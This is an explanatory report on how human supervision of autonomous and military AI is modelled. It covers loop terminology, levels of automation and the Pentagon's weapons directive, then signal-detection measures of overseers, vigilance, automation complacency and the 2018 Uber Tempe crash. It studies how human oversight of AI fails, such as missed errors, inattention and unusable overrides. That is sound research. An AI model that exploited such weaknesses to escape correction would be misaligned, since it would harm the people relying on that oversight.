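# Human-in-the-loop supervision of autonomous and military AI systems: how the human's role is modelled

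## What it means to put a human in, on or out of the loop

Human supervision of autonomous systems means that a person approves, watches or can stop what a machine does by itself. Armed forces rely on it for drones and missile defences, hospitals for diagnostic software, and software companies for programs that act on a user's behalf. Three common phrases describe the person's position. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person approves or makes the decision. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts without further human intervention once activated.

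The same drone can have a human in, on or out of the loop. The American company Anduril sells armed forces the Altius, a drone that works with the company's Lattice software. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Altius can recognise and track targets and run an entire mission without help. Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", meaning that the drone carries out the attack and the operator steps in if something goes wrong. In a 2023 interview, though, Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a possible target, an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, which puts the human in the loop. The human would be out of the loop if jamming cut the radio link after launch and the drone's settings let it attack anyway, though nobody has reported this of the Altius.

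A system with a human in the loop can have the same airframe and sensors as one with a human on the loop. They differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system does not attack, whereas with a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead. If the communication link is cut, an operator on the loop cannot stop the attack.

### Supervisory control

The loop in these phrases comes from control engineering. A sensor measures something, a controller works out a correction, an actuator carries it out, and the sensor measures the result. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT who studied remotely operated machines, distinguished two ways of adding a person. In direct teleoperation, the person's hand movements drive the machine. In supervisory control, the person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed, while the machine runs the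 inner loop of sensing and correcting. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a drawing by Sheridan and colleagues as perhaps one of the earliest to show such a loop. The circuit it shows, from sensor to actuator, can run without a person, and a designer can extend it to include one.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five tasks. In the drone example, the operator *plans* by deciding what the mission is for, where the drone may fly and what it may attack. The operator then *instructs* the system by entering those decisions in a form the software can use. While the drone flies, the operator *monitors* it and, if it heads for the wrong vehicle, *intervenes* by aborting the attack or entering new instructions. Afterwards the operator *learns* from what happened and plans the next mission differently. The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop"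 describe only monitoring and intervening. Even a weapon that nobody can recall has a supervisor who planned its mission and instructed it, so some military writers say that the human's decision comes before launch and the loop should include it.

"In the loop" is also confusing because in everyday speech it means being kept informed, as when an office worker receives copies of messages but normally does not have to act on them. Wilson and colleagues call this an information loop and contrast it with a control loop, in which a person's decision changes what the machine does next. A drone operator with live video and an abort button that does not work is only in an information loop. Wilson and colleagues would drop the metaphor altogether for decision software, because a decision about a loan, for example, does not normally flow back to the sources of the data used to make it. They use the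 word "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for the habit of mentioning a human in the loop to make such software sound safe. Their objection to the metaphor is weaker for a drone, which has sensors, motors and usually a radio link to a person.

### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about undersea robots, proposed a ten-level scale for how work is divided between human and computer. Later writers mostly use the 2000 wording by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which is roughly as follows.

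| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among them and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Following the suggestion or ignoring it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
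| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a limited time for a veto | Vetoing, or letting it run |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Waiting to hear |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The human is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. Above that, the loop terms fit less neatly, because the person learns of an action only after the computer has taken it. Some actions can still be corrected at that point, such as wrongly filtering a message into a junk folder, but a missile strike cannot be undone.

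A single number also can't show how automation varies across a system's tasks. The Altius finds and follows targets with hardly any human help, yet reportedly needs a person's approval before it attacks, so "level 5" describes the attack decision but almost none of the steps before it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this by rating automation separately at four stages. *Gathering information* ranges from sensors that a person points by hand to software that filters what the person sees. *Analysing information* includes making predictions and combining many readings into one assessment. *Choosing an action* is the stage that the ten levels naturally fit, and *carrying it out* is rated by how much of the physical work the machine does.

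Breast-cancer screening makes a useful civilian comparison. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe an arrangement in which software scans mammograms and flags likely abnormalities, while a radiologist reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend further tests. The two systems would sit on the four scales roughly like this:

| Stage | Altius, as reportedly used | Mammogram software |
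|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the drone's own sensors search and track | Low: hospital staff take the images |
| Analysing it | High: software recognises targets | High: software flags likely abnormalities |
| Choosing an action | Middle, about level 5: the operator decides whether to attack | Low: the radiologist decides on further tests |
| Carrying it out | High: the drone flies the attack | None: staff carry out the tests |

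Only the third row differs between the Altius as marketed and the Altius as reportedly used. The rest of the drone's automation is the same, including the part that determines what the operator knows. The radiologist can look at the original image and read the patient's file, but a distant operator may have little to go on except what the drone sends back. Wilson and colleagues, drawing on older aviation research, point out that when automation takes over monitoring, information flows to the machine instead of to the person, who can then lose situation awareness. Situation awareness is the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. Heavy automation of the first two stages can therefore weaken a decision that formally still belongs entirely to a human.

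### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux argue that going from level 5 to level 6 is a change of kind, although the ten-level scale treats it as one step like any other. Their test is whether the process could still produce its output without the person's contribution. If it could not, the person is in the loop, *constitutive* of the process and acting as a gate. If the process runs by default but the person could prevent or change its output, the person is on the loop, in a *corrective* role, like a switch outside the process.

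The test settles some awkward cases. A compulsory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become, because nothing happens without it. An overseer who watches closely, sees nothing wrong and leaves the system alone has made no causal difference to that output, but the watching still matters because the overseer would have vetoed a faulty one. A person on the loop who intervenes becomes necessary for the outcome of that intervention, which is why the two roles can feel alike to the people performing them. The roles differ for all the other outcomes, which the system produces without any action by the person on the loop.

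Baum and Laux also sort the corrective role by when the correction can take effect:

- In the *synchronous* form a person can step in before the output takes effect. This includes a reviewer who checks a whole batch of decisions before their release, however long the batch has been waiting.
- In the *asynchronous* form a person reads logs or audits afterwards and changes how the system will behave next time.
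- In the *anticipatory* form a person sets limits before the system runs and can revise them in the light of what it does.

In their self-driving car example, one driver has several of these roles, depending on the decision. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, because the car asks the driver to confirm each one. The driver is on the loop for routing, because the car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. The car brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react, but the driver may be able to adjust how sensitive the braking is, which is anticipatory control.

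The anticipatory form stretches the phrase "on the loop" considerably. A commander who sets a weapon's search area and time limit but cannot reach it after launch has shaped the attack but cannot stop it. In the ordinary military sense, that commander is out of the loop for the attack itself. The narrower usage is safer for weapons, because a revision before the next mission cannot undo the harm done in the last one.

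### The Pentagon's categories, and software that is not a weapon

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, classifies weapons without using the loop terms. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets operators step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security roughly matches semi-autonomous to a human in the loop and operator-supervised to a human on the loop. An autonomous weapon without that supervision corresponds to a human out of the loop.

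The match is loose because the directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones, so its main dividing line runs between weapons whose targets a person selects and weapons that select their own. That is close to Baum and Laux's line between gate and switch, but under the directive the human's decision can come well before the strike. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles that home in on a target after launch, provided that tactics and procedures maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only what the operator chose. It also includes attacks on a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, though not on every tank of a given model. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek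 cover. The definition does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one and still count as attacking what a human selected.

Writers disagree even about how to classify weapons that have been in service for decades. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that a human normally controls it directly, but when more threats come in than a person can track, the operator turns on an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. If the operator can still halt it, the automatic mode puts a human on the loop. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classifies the Phalanx as out-of-the-loop because a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The entry also uses "on the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, a lower level of autonomy than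 the one Just Security uses it for. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, would prefer to drop the loop terms entirely. He points out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and that it suggests a continuous tactical oversight that even many conventional weapons do not have.

A decision-support system falls outside all three categories. It analyses data and proposes targets or actions for a person to accept or reject, but it doesn't fire anything. The Department of Defense excludes systems that are not weapon systems from the directive, and most readers apply its categories to the munition. Suppose that software picks out a building, an officer accepts the proposal within seconds, and a guided missile destroys the building. The missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, but the software that found the building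 has no category.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes closing this gap by counting targeting software as an autonomous weapon system whenever it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but no revised text has appeared publicly. Even under the CSIS definition, software would not count as an autonomous weapon system if an officer had to approve each of its proposals.

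### What a level leaves out

The disagreement over the Phalanx is partly about words, but it also involves two different criteria for classifying a system: whether an override exists, and whether a person could use it in time. The main weakness of scales of automation is that they address only the first criterion. They show who acts, but not whether the person can do the job. Level 5, for example, includes both an officer with ten minutes, a clear video feed and one proposal to consider, and an officer with ten seconds and two hundred proposals in the queue.

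Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted research on supervisory control into five levels in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, and judged each by whether the person has the time and attention to deliberate. At the highest level, a commander knows the target area at the time of the attack, can react to changes and can call the attack off. At the next, a person chooses from a list of targets drawn up by a computer, which might be acceptable if there is enough time. Sharkey rejects the other three levels, in which the person only approves the computer's choice, has only a short time to veto it, or leaves the attack to a fully autonomous system.

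Sharkey's rejection of approval is striking because approval is what most people mean by a human in the loop. His reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who approved the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. The experiment is evidence of a danger, but it does not establish that every approval arrangement fails. Sharkey allows that time and attention could make choosing from a list acceptable, and he does not make clear why they could never do the same for approval.

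Baum and Laux similarly argue that someone who clicks "approve" on every output without judging it is in the loop but oversees nothing. They call a person a human overseer only if that person is prepared for the role and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They also consider how far the person's judgment depends on the machine. A judge who reads a computer's risk score can still reason independently about the case. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through a digital overlay could not form the same judgment without the machine, and is to that extent a poorer check on it. An operator watching video on which software has already drawn a box around a "tank" is somewhere between the two.

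Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens told designers to choose a level of automation by its effects on workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. They did not offer the levels as a measure of how well people perform. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) list what oversight depends on: how much overseers can know about the system, how much power they have to change its effects, whether they can stay attentive and respond to what they notice, and what motivates them.

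Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who, over three months, reviewed a teaching chatbot's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. Under Baum and Laux's scheme, the tutors were asynchronously on the loop. But the lecturer first wanted to establish how good the comments were, and the team used them to update the chatbot only once. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their interventions mattered, even after the interface was redesigned. Faas and colleagues concluded that the tutors lacked a sense of impact because of a fault in the oversight arrangement, which no interface design could fix.

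## From a machine's signal to a human's action: the steps and how they are measured

To catch a machine's error, a person has to complete several steps in order. Suppose targeting software labels a civilian bus as a military truck and proposes a strike. The officer reviewing the proposal has to notice something odd in the image, understand that the vehicle is a bus, believe this over the software's label, and reject the proposal in time. If any step fails, the strike goes ahead, and no one can tell from the outcome alone which step failed. Researchers therefore describe supervision as a chain of steps and try to measure each one separately.

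### Cranor's framework

A detailed version of the chain comes from computer security, where programs rely on people to heed warnings, choose strong passwords and avoid fraudulent websites. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) sets out the steps between a message and what its recipient does. Her "human in the loop" is anyone whose actions affect whether the system stays secure, a broader group than the people whose approval it needs. Cranor adapted an existing model of how people respond to warnings, adding the possibilities that an attacker or a fault blocks the message and that the person is incapable of doing what it demands.

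The chain begins with a *communication*. Cranor distinguishes warnings, which call for immediate action, from notices, status indicators, training and written policies. A drone operator receives all five kinds, from cockpit-style alarms to rules on when to use force. A communication can be passive, like an icon that changes colour, or active, like Firefox refusing to load a suspected fraudulent page until the user clicks to override the block. Frequent active warnings about minor hazards can lead people to ignore warnings about serious ones.

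A browser warning appears because software has detected a hazard, but the label on the bus comes with no warning because the software has not detected its own mistake. In such cases, Cranor advises treating the missing communication as part of the cause and considering what message could have prevented the failure. For the bus, that might be a display of the software's uncertainty.

Two kinds of *impediment* can keep a message from getting through. Other alerts, noise and the person's main task can distract the person from it, and faults or attackers can block or falsify it. Cranor cites a demonstration in which malicious web servers made browsers show the padlock icon of a secure connection when there was none. This part of the framework applies to weapons almost unchanged, since an enemy has good reason to jam a video link or use decoys.

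*Delivery* requires the person to notice the message and attend to it long enough to take it in. In one eye-tracking study that Cranor cites, most people visiting secure websites never looked for the padlock. *Processing* means understanding the message and knowing what to do about it. A driver may understand that the car is handing back control without knowing whether to brake or steer. *Application* means remembering what one has learned and recognising a new situation in which it applies. Cranor notes that recognition may be unnecessary when a warning appears automatically at the moment of danger. Recognition matters much more for someone supervising a weapon that gives no sign of error, because that person has to spot the error from training alone.

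A person who has understood everything may still decide not to act. Cranor attributes this to *beliefs and motivation*: whether people think that the message is accurate, that they can carry out the response, that it will work, and that it is worth the interruption. The tutors Faas and colleagues studied had trouble at this step because they doubted that their comments changed anything. Computer security warnings usually interrupt some other task. Checking is the main task for an officer reviewing targets, but pressure to approve strikes quickly can have a similar effect.

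*Capability* covers the knowledge, skills and equipment that the response requires. Many people break password rules, for example, because they can't memorise random-looking strings. Cranor's list omits time, which is the main thing to add for weapons and vehicles, because a moving car, unlike a browser warning, can't wait for an answer. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated cars in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. At 100 km/h, a car covers 750 metres in that time.

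The last step is *behaviour*, where people can still fail to carry out a correct decision. They may not find the right control, forget a step, press the wrong button, or be unable to tell whether their action worked. For example, an operator who sends an abort command over a weak radio link may be unable to tell whether the drone received it. Cranor also warns that attackers can exploit predictable behaviour. They can guess some picture-based passwords because users tend to pick attractive faces. Similarly, an enemy could exploit knowing which images reviewers usually approve.

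Cranor meant the framework as a checklist and deliberately left the relations between its parts vague, since people may skip or repeat steps. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a shorter chain for AI systems in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that overseers detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires that overseers are able to act and that some feasible action would help. Being able to act, in their account, includes having the authority to do so, which Cranor's list of skills and equipment leaves out. A junior analyst who recognises the bus but has no authority to stop the strike would fail at that step.

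### Endsley's model of oversight

In 2017, Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, published a model of how people oversee autonomous systems. The model centres on situation awareness, which depends on where people direct their attention and how actively they are engaged in the task. Trust and workload affect attention, and designers influence all of these through the interface and how much they automate. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) says the interface should make clear what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

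Cranor's chain starts when a message arrives, but Endsley also considers the hours before it, when nothing is wrong. Someone who has been watching passively is slow to detect a problem and then slow to work out what the machine has been doing. Endsley calls this the *automation conundrum*: the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

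Endsley's example is the self-driving car. In 2015, Waymo's test cars in California drove an average of 1,244 miles between disengagements (occasions when automated driving stopped). In 2017 the average was 5,596 miles, so the test driver was needed less than a quarter as often but still had to be ready. Endsley compares these figures with a human average of about 490,000 miles per crash. The comparison is rough, because many disengagements would not have ended in a crash.

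A designer can use Cranor's checklist to look for the weakest step and fix it, but Endsley's model implies that fixing one part may make another worse. For example, people have less reason to watch software when it becomes more accurate.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Both models explain why an overseer might miss an error, but neither gives a way to score how well the overseer does. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell faint signals from noise. Here the signal is a machine error. Rejecting a wrong recommendation is a *hit*, accepting one is a *miss*, and rejecting a correct one is a *false alarm*.

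Langer and colleagues separate two things that a simple count of caught errors mixes up. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. *Response bias* is how readily the person reports an error, given the same evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity, pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A person who rejects right and wrong recommendations at the same rate has a d′ of 0, no matter how many errors they catch.

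In a hypothetical example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. For each wrong one, the supervisor has a 0.8 chance of noticing a sign of the error, a 0.7 chance of understanding it, a 0.8 chance of disbelieving the software and a 0.9 chance of acting in time. The chance of completing all four steps is only about 0.40, although no single step looks especially weak. The supervisor also overrules 4% of the 950 correct recommendations.

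| | Supervisor rejects | Supervisor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 (hits) | 30 (misses) | 50 |
| Correct recommendations | 38 (false alarms) | 912 | 950 |

The hit rate of 0.40 has a z of about −0.25 and the false-alarm rate of 0.04 has a z of about −1.75, so d′ is about 1.5. Real results can be similar. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of AI that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and with 10% of the AI's correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

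Signal detection needs an agreed standard for what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues point out that an overseer can't reliably detect unfairness without first choosing a definition of fairness. The same problem arises with weapons. Mistaking a bus for a truck is an error by any standard, but whether it is wrong to strike a real military truck parked beside a school depends on how much risk to civilians the rules allow.

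The meanings of "hit" and "false alarm" also vary between studies. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice, and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the theory to an autonomous weapon, where a false alarm is an attack when no target is present. For someone supervising that weapon, such an attack is the signal to detect.

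### When a supervisor improves results

In the illustration, the software alone would have been right 950 times. With the supervisor, 30 errors get through and 38 good recommendations are lost, so the outcome is right 932 times. The supervisor can tell good recommendations from bad ones but still makes the total worse, because there are 19 times as many good ones to reject by mistake. Under the definition used by the EU's data protection authority (EDPS, 2025), effective oversight must have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, so this would not qualify.

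That count treats every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely the case. The supervisor does more good than harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 1.9 times (38/20) as bad as rejecting a correct one. A strike on a bus full of civilians is presumably far worse than letting one truck escape. For a ship under missile attack, rejecting a correct recommendation to fire can be the worse mistake, because the missile may sink the ship.

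Unequal costs also affect how suspicious the supervisor should be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the standard result from signal detection theory for people who check AI-assisted work. In simplified form, a person should reject a recommendation when the evidence is more than β times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one, where

β = (correct recommendations ÷ wrong ones) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

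The loss from a miss or a false alarm includes the benefit that the correct decision would have brought. If the two losses are equal in the illustration, β is 19, and a supervisor with a d′ of 1.5 should reject only about nine recommendations in 1,000, of which six are errors and three are good. If the loss from a miss is 20 times the loss from a false alarm, β falls just below 1, and the same supervisor should reject about 260, of which 39 are errors and 224 are good. Rejecting a quarter of all recommendations would then be the right policy, though few commanders would tolerate it.

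The chain limits how many errors the supervisor can stop, and the formula leaves this limit out. The supervisor notices 80% of errors and acts in time on 90% of those that get that far, so even with perfect understanding and complete readiness to disbelieve the software, they would stop only 72%. To catch 39 out of 50, or 78%, they would have to reject some recommendations in which nothing looked wrong.

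Better software makes supervision harder to justify. If only 10 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong and the supervisor performed as before, the supervisor would catch four errors and reject about 40 good recommendations. A miss would then have to do about ten times as much harm as a false alarm for the supervision to be worthwhile. Any loss of attention like that described by Endsley would raise that figure further. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) note the related irony that developers often build AI systems to outdo human experts, who then have to correct them. They describe the research on whether human oversight helps as mixed.

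Gaube and colleagues count correcting individual errors as one benefit of human supervision. Another is that a person can take over when the system fails altogether, which can justify having a supervisor who adds nothing in normal operation. The most demanding aim is for the human and the AI together to do better than either would alone.

### What multiplying the steps hides

Multiplying the four chances is correct if each one is measured only on cases that passed the step before. If the numbers come from separate experiments, multiplying them works only if the steps are independent, so that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Tiredness or a heavy workload can break this independence by lowering the chance of success at several steps at once.

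Suppose that half of the 50 errors occur in calm periods and half in busy ones. In calm periods the supervisor's chances at the four steps are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, and in busy periods they are 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. The averages are the same as in the original illustration, but the supervisor now catches 18 of the 25 errors in calm periods and only five of the 25 in busy ones. The total of 23 is slightly better than the original 20, even though the supervisor misses most of the errors in busy periods. If 40 of the 50 errors occurred in busy periods, the total would drop to about 15.

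Errors can also be linked. If a flaw in the software makes it mistake a certain model of bus for a truck, a supervisor who doesn't know that model may miss every case. Adding a second supervisor with the same chances would raise the number of errors caught from 20 to 32 only if the two people tend to miss different errors. They may also rely on each other. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system with two designated overseers and identified a risk that responsibility would be diffused between the two.

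The illustration is not a forecast for a real weapon. A US National Academies committee reviewed models of military teams that combine people and AI, and judged in *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* that none had yet progressed to computational models or to measuring how much each factor matters.

### How researchers measure the steps

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the overseers reject. The test must also include correct outputs, preferably some that look surprising. Otherwise, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out, it rewards suspicion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests AI models as overseers, gives the example of a 99% hit rate with a 58% false-alarm rate. In the illustration above, an overseer with those rates would catch nearly all 50 errors but reject about 550 good recommendations. The same study records whether an overseer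 who rejects an error identifies what was wrong with it, because a suspicious overseer can reject an error without spotting the fault.

Small tests need a correction. A person who catches all five planted errors has a hit rate of 1, which makes z infinite. Researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, which gives 5.5 out of 6, or about 0.92. Even so, five errors give little information about any one person's ability.

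The share of errors that overseers catch also depends on how large the planted errors are. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of errors when the AI's rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off, so a researcher can make overseers look better by planting larger errors. About a quarter of the outputs they checked were wrong. People who see errors that often have good reason to stay alert, and they may catch a smaller share from a system that is wrong once in a thousand times.

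*EduPanel* also shows why it matters which response a study counts. The experts could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They often recognised the planted errors, but revised their ratings only slightly more often in cases with an error (21%) than in cases without one (17%). This small difference does not necessarily mean they failed to act on the errors, because an expert who spots a wrong AI rating has no reason to change their own if it was already right. For a weapon, the response to count would be whether the operator stopped the attack.

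Planted errors show that the chain broke, but often not at which step. To test understanding, researchers can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which they freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask participants what was happening and what would happen next. This tests what people know at that moment rather than how aware they feel, but it interrupts the task and relies partly on memory. Response times help to separate people who never reacted from those who reacted too late, though a fast approval can come from an expert or from someone who didn't look. Eye tracking shows whether a person looked at the relevant part of the screen, and for how long.

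Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) combined these methods in a US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. Twenty-four Army aviators each completed four sessions of a computer task that involved doing several jobs at once, and an automated aid could take over part of the work. The researchers varied whether the display explained the aid's state and reasons, and whether the aviators chose to hand over a task or the system forced them to. They measured situation awareness with frozen-screen questions and self-ratings, and recorded heart activity, pupil size, eye movements and how much the aviators relied on the aid.

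The explanatory display changed how the aviators scanned the screen, but they scored better on understanding and anticipating events with the plainer one. With only the eye-movement data, a reader could have mistaken the change in scanning for a gain in understanding.

Four sessions at a computer can't reproduce months of routine work or the risk that a mistake will kill someone. Faas and colleagues note that most research on oversight consists of short laboratory studies outside people's everyday jobs. An experiment lasting an afternoon is unlikely to reveal the repetitiveness that the tutors in their field study complained of. The field study also has limits, since eight tutors are too few for statistical tests and the researchers did not plant errors to see how many the tutors would catch.

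Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI erodes the abilities overseers need, including critical thinking and knowledge of the work. A single test of newly trained people would miss this decline. Retesting them after months on the job could detect it, if researchers could separate loss of skill from the effects of boredom and software changes.

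Repeated testing is expensive, and regulators may prefer something simpler. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between checklists, which are easy to use but may be ineffective, and experiments, which take far more resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that an abort button exists and that the operator has completed a course, but would need an experiment to find out how often the operator would press the button when it mattered.

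## Attention: long monitoring and many machines at once

The supervisor in the earlier illustration had a 0.8 chance of noticing a sign of an error. In practice, that chance depends on how long the supervisor has been watching, what else they have to do, and how many machines need attention at once.

### Watching for something rare

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a blank dial instead of a radar screen. Its pointer moved one step a second, and they had to report each time it jumped two steps, which happened about 12 times in each half hour. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later one. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance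 decrement*. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive through tests that lasted over two hours.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline in attention. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

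Psychologists still disagree about what declines. In signal detection theory, watchers may become less sensitive, or they may become more reluctant to report what they see. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found growing reluctance, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a clock hand that sometimes paused, found falling sensitivity. Some researchers proposed that reluctance dominates when events come slowly and that sensitivity falls when they come fast. Klein and Feltmate describe recent challenges to the claim about fast events, including the possibility that people stop attending for part of a long watch.

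This third explanation is hard to distinguish from the other two using test scores. Suppose a supervisor who is looking at the screen catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 4% of correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. If the same person looks away half the time, the rates fall to 40% and 2%, so d′ appears to drop to about 1.8 and the person appears more reluctant to report errors. Yet their judgment is as good as before whenever they look. Training in recognising errors would do little for this supervisor, but an alarm that sounds when they look away might help a lot.

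People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disc was slightly larger. These rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total. When they were more common, people caught a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. The rates of detection and false alarms both tended to fall over time, while sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of row apart, stayed the same.

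### Why steady automation is harder to monitor

Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who had only one job, supervisors often have several. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a computer flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

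After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected roughly a third of its failures, while people whose routine kept changing detected roughly four-fifths. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of routine.

So the participants could see the failures, but they had trouble because they had other work to do. The most likely explanation is that people attend to whatever they expect to need attention. Steering visibly goes wrong within seconds if nobody attends to it. People can settle into rarely checking a routine that behaves the same way for 20 minutes, whereas one that changes every ten minutes keeps giving them reasons to check.

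Researchers call this kind of under-monitoring *complacency*, which suggests laziness. But it is sensible to check a reliable instrument less often than an unreliable one, and a person with three tasks has to neglect something. Checking less often becomes dangerous when the checks are too rare given the harm a single missed failure could do.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, which put her on the loop. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives roughly the following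 timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
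| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds off braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it failed to detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Uber had added the one-second delay before braking to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, and it expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. The software gave the operator no signal during that second.

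The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads during the trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. During the final glance, which lasted five seconds, the car travelled about 100 metres. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

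Complacency fits this case better than the vigilance decrement, which explains little of it. The operator's attention did not gradually fade during the trip. She had put the phone in place before the drive, and a camera recorded her looking towards it before the car left Uber's premises. Complacency is plausible because she had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and gave her failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause.

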